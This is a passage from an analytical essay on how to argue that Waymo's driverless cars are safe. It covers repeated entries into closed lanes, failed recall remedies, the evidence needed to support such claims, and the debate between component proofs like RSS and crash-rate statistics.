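Keeping the following distances that RSS requires would not have prevented either event, because a car can keep them all while entering an empty closed lane or overtaking a patrol car. The missing requirements concern where the car may drive and whose instructions it must follow. Waymo has not published why the three cars entered the closed lane, but they probably shared a cause, since they ran the same software and met the same closure.

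An argument that loses one of its claims in this way has to be reopened beyond the faulty function:

| Claim | Contrary event | Evidence needed before relying on it again |
|---|---|---|
| Cars keep out of deep water | San Antonio, then Atlanta after an update | Tests on other streets and in other storms; a count of needless stops |
| Cars recognise a closed road | More than a dozen entries by June; three cars on 5 November | Entries per closure met, by type of barrier and signs |
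| Cars respond correctly to police | The traffic break on Interstate 280 | Tests in which police slow, divert and stop traffic |
| A recall remedy removes the hazard | Repeats after the flooding and construction remedies | An explanation of why the company's checks passed a remedy that failed |

The last claim is the most important, because it supports all the others. Further violations also followed Waymo's school-bus remedy. After three such repeats, an assessor should give less weight to the company's assurance that an update has solved a problem and ask for more evidence from independent tests.

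How much evidence a remedy needs depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry, in a representative mix of layouts. Many of these could come from simulations and closed tracks, and the rest from cars with safety drivers. The DMV requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, but has not published a number.

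### Components, outcomes or both

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the fullest case for basing safety arguments on models of a vehicle's parts. A car that causes one fatal crash per million hours on average has a better than one-in-three chance of driving a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. To support their target of one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and they argue that it would have to repeat them after any change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulator that accurately reproduces one version of the software may still omit how human drivers react to an odd manoeuvre that a new version makes.

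These are strong objections to relying on mileage alone, although the target is a thousand times stricter than the assumed human rate, and not every small change makes old miles worthless. The proposed alternative also depends on data, since the RSS proof is only as good as the perception rates and the independence assumption behind it.

People who judge safety by outcomes reply that robotaxis already crash less than human drivers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes from its study that the driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record. Restricting a safer car would lead to more crashes. If 3,900 robotaxis each drove 100 miles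 a day and crashed at the rate IIHS found, they would have about 400 fewer police-reportable crashes a year than human drivers over the same distance.

But this argument supports the service as a whole, and a regulator can restrict one part of it. The IIHS figures predate public freeway rides, so they are poor evidence about closing freeways to the cars. The DMV kept most of the benefit the study measured by leaving city streets open, and it removed the cars from the freeways, where they had repeatedly entered work zones.

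Other experts use both kinds of evidence. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco accepts that automated vehicles are safer based on the data, but says they often cannot understand context. Koopman welcomed the restriction as firmer action than regulators had taken before. UL 4600 and the UN rules also require evidence from both before deployment and during service.

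Combining component and whole-vehicle evidence is the most convincing approach, provided that each kind is used only for claims it can support. A following-distance proof can support the claim that the planner keeps its distance when perception is accurate. Crash records can support the claim that common crashes are rarer than with human drivers. Neither can support the claim that a car will stay out of a closed freeway lane. To support that claim, Waymo needs to test its cars against many kinds of closure, then publish the number of entries per closure once its cars return.
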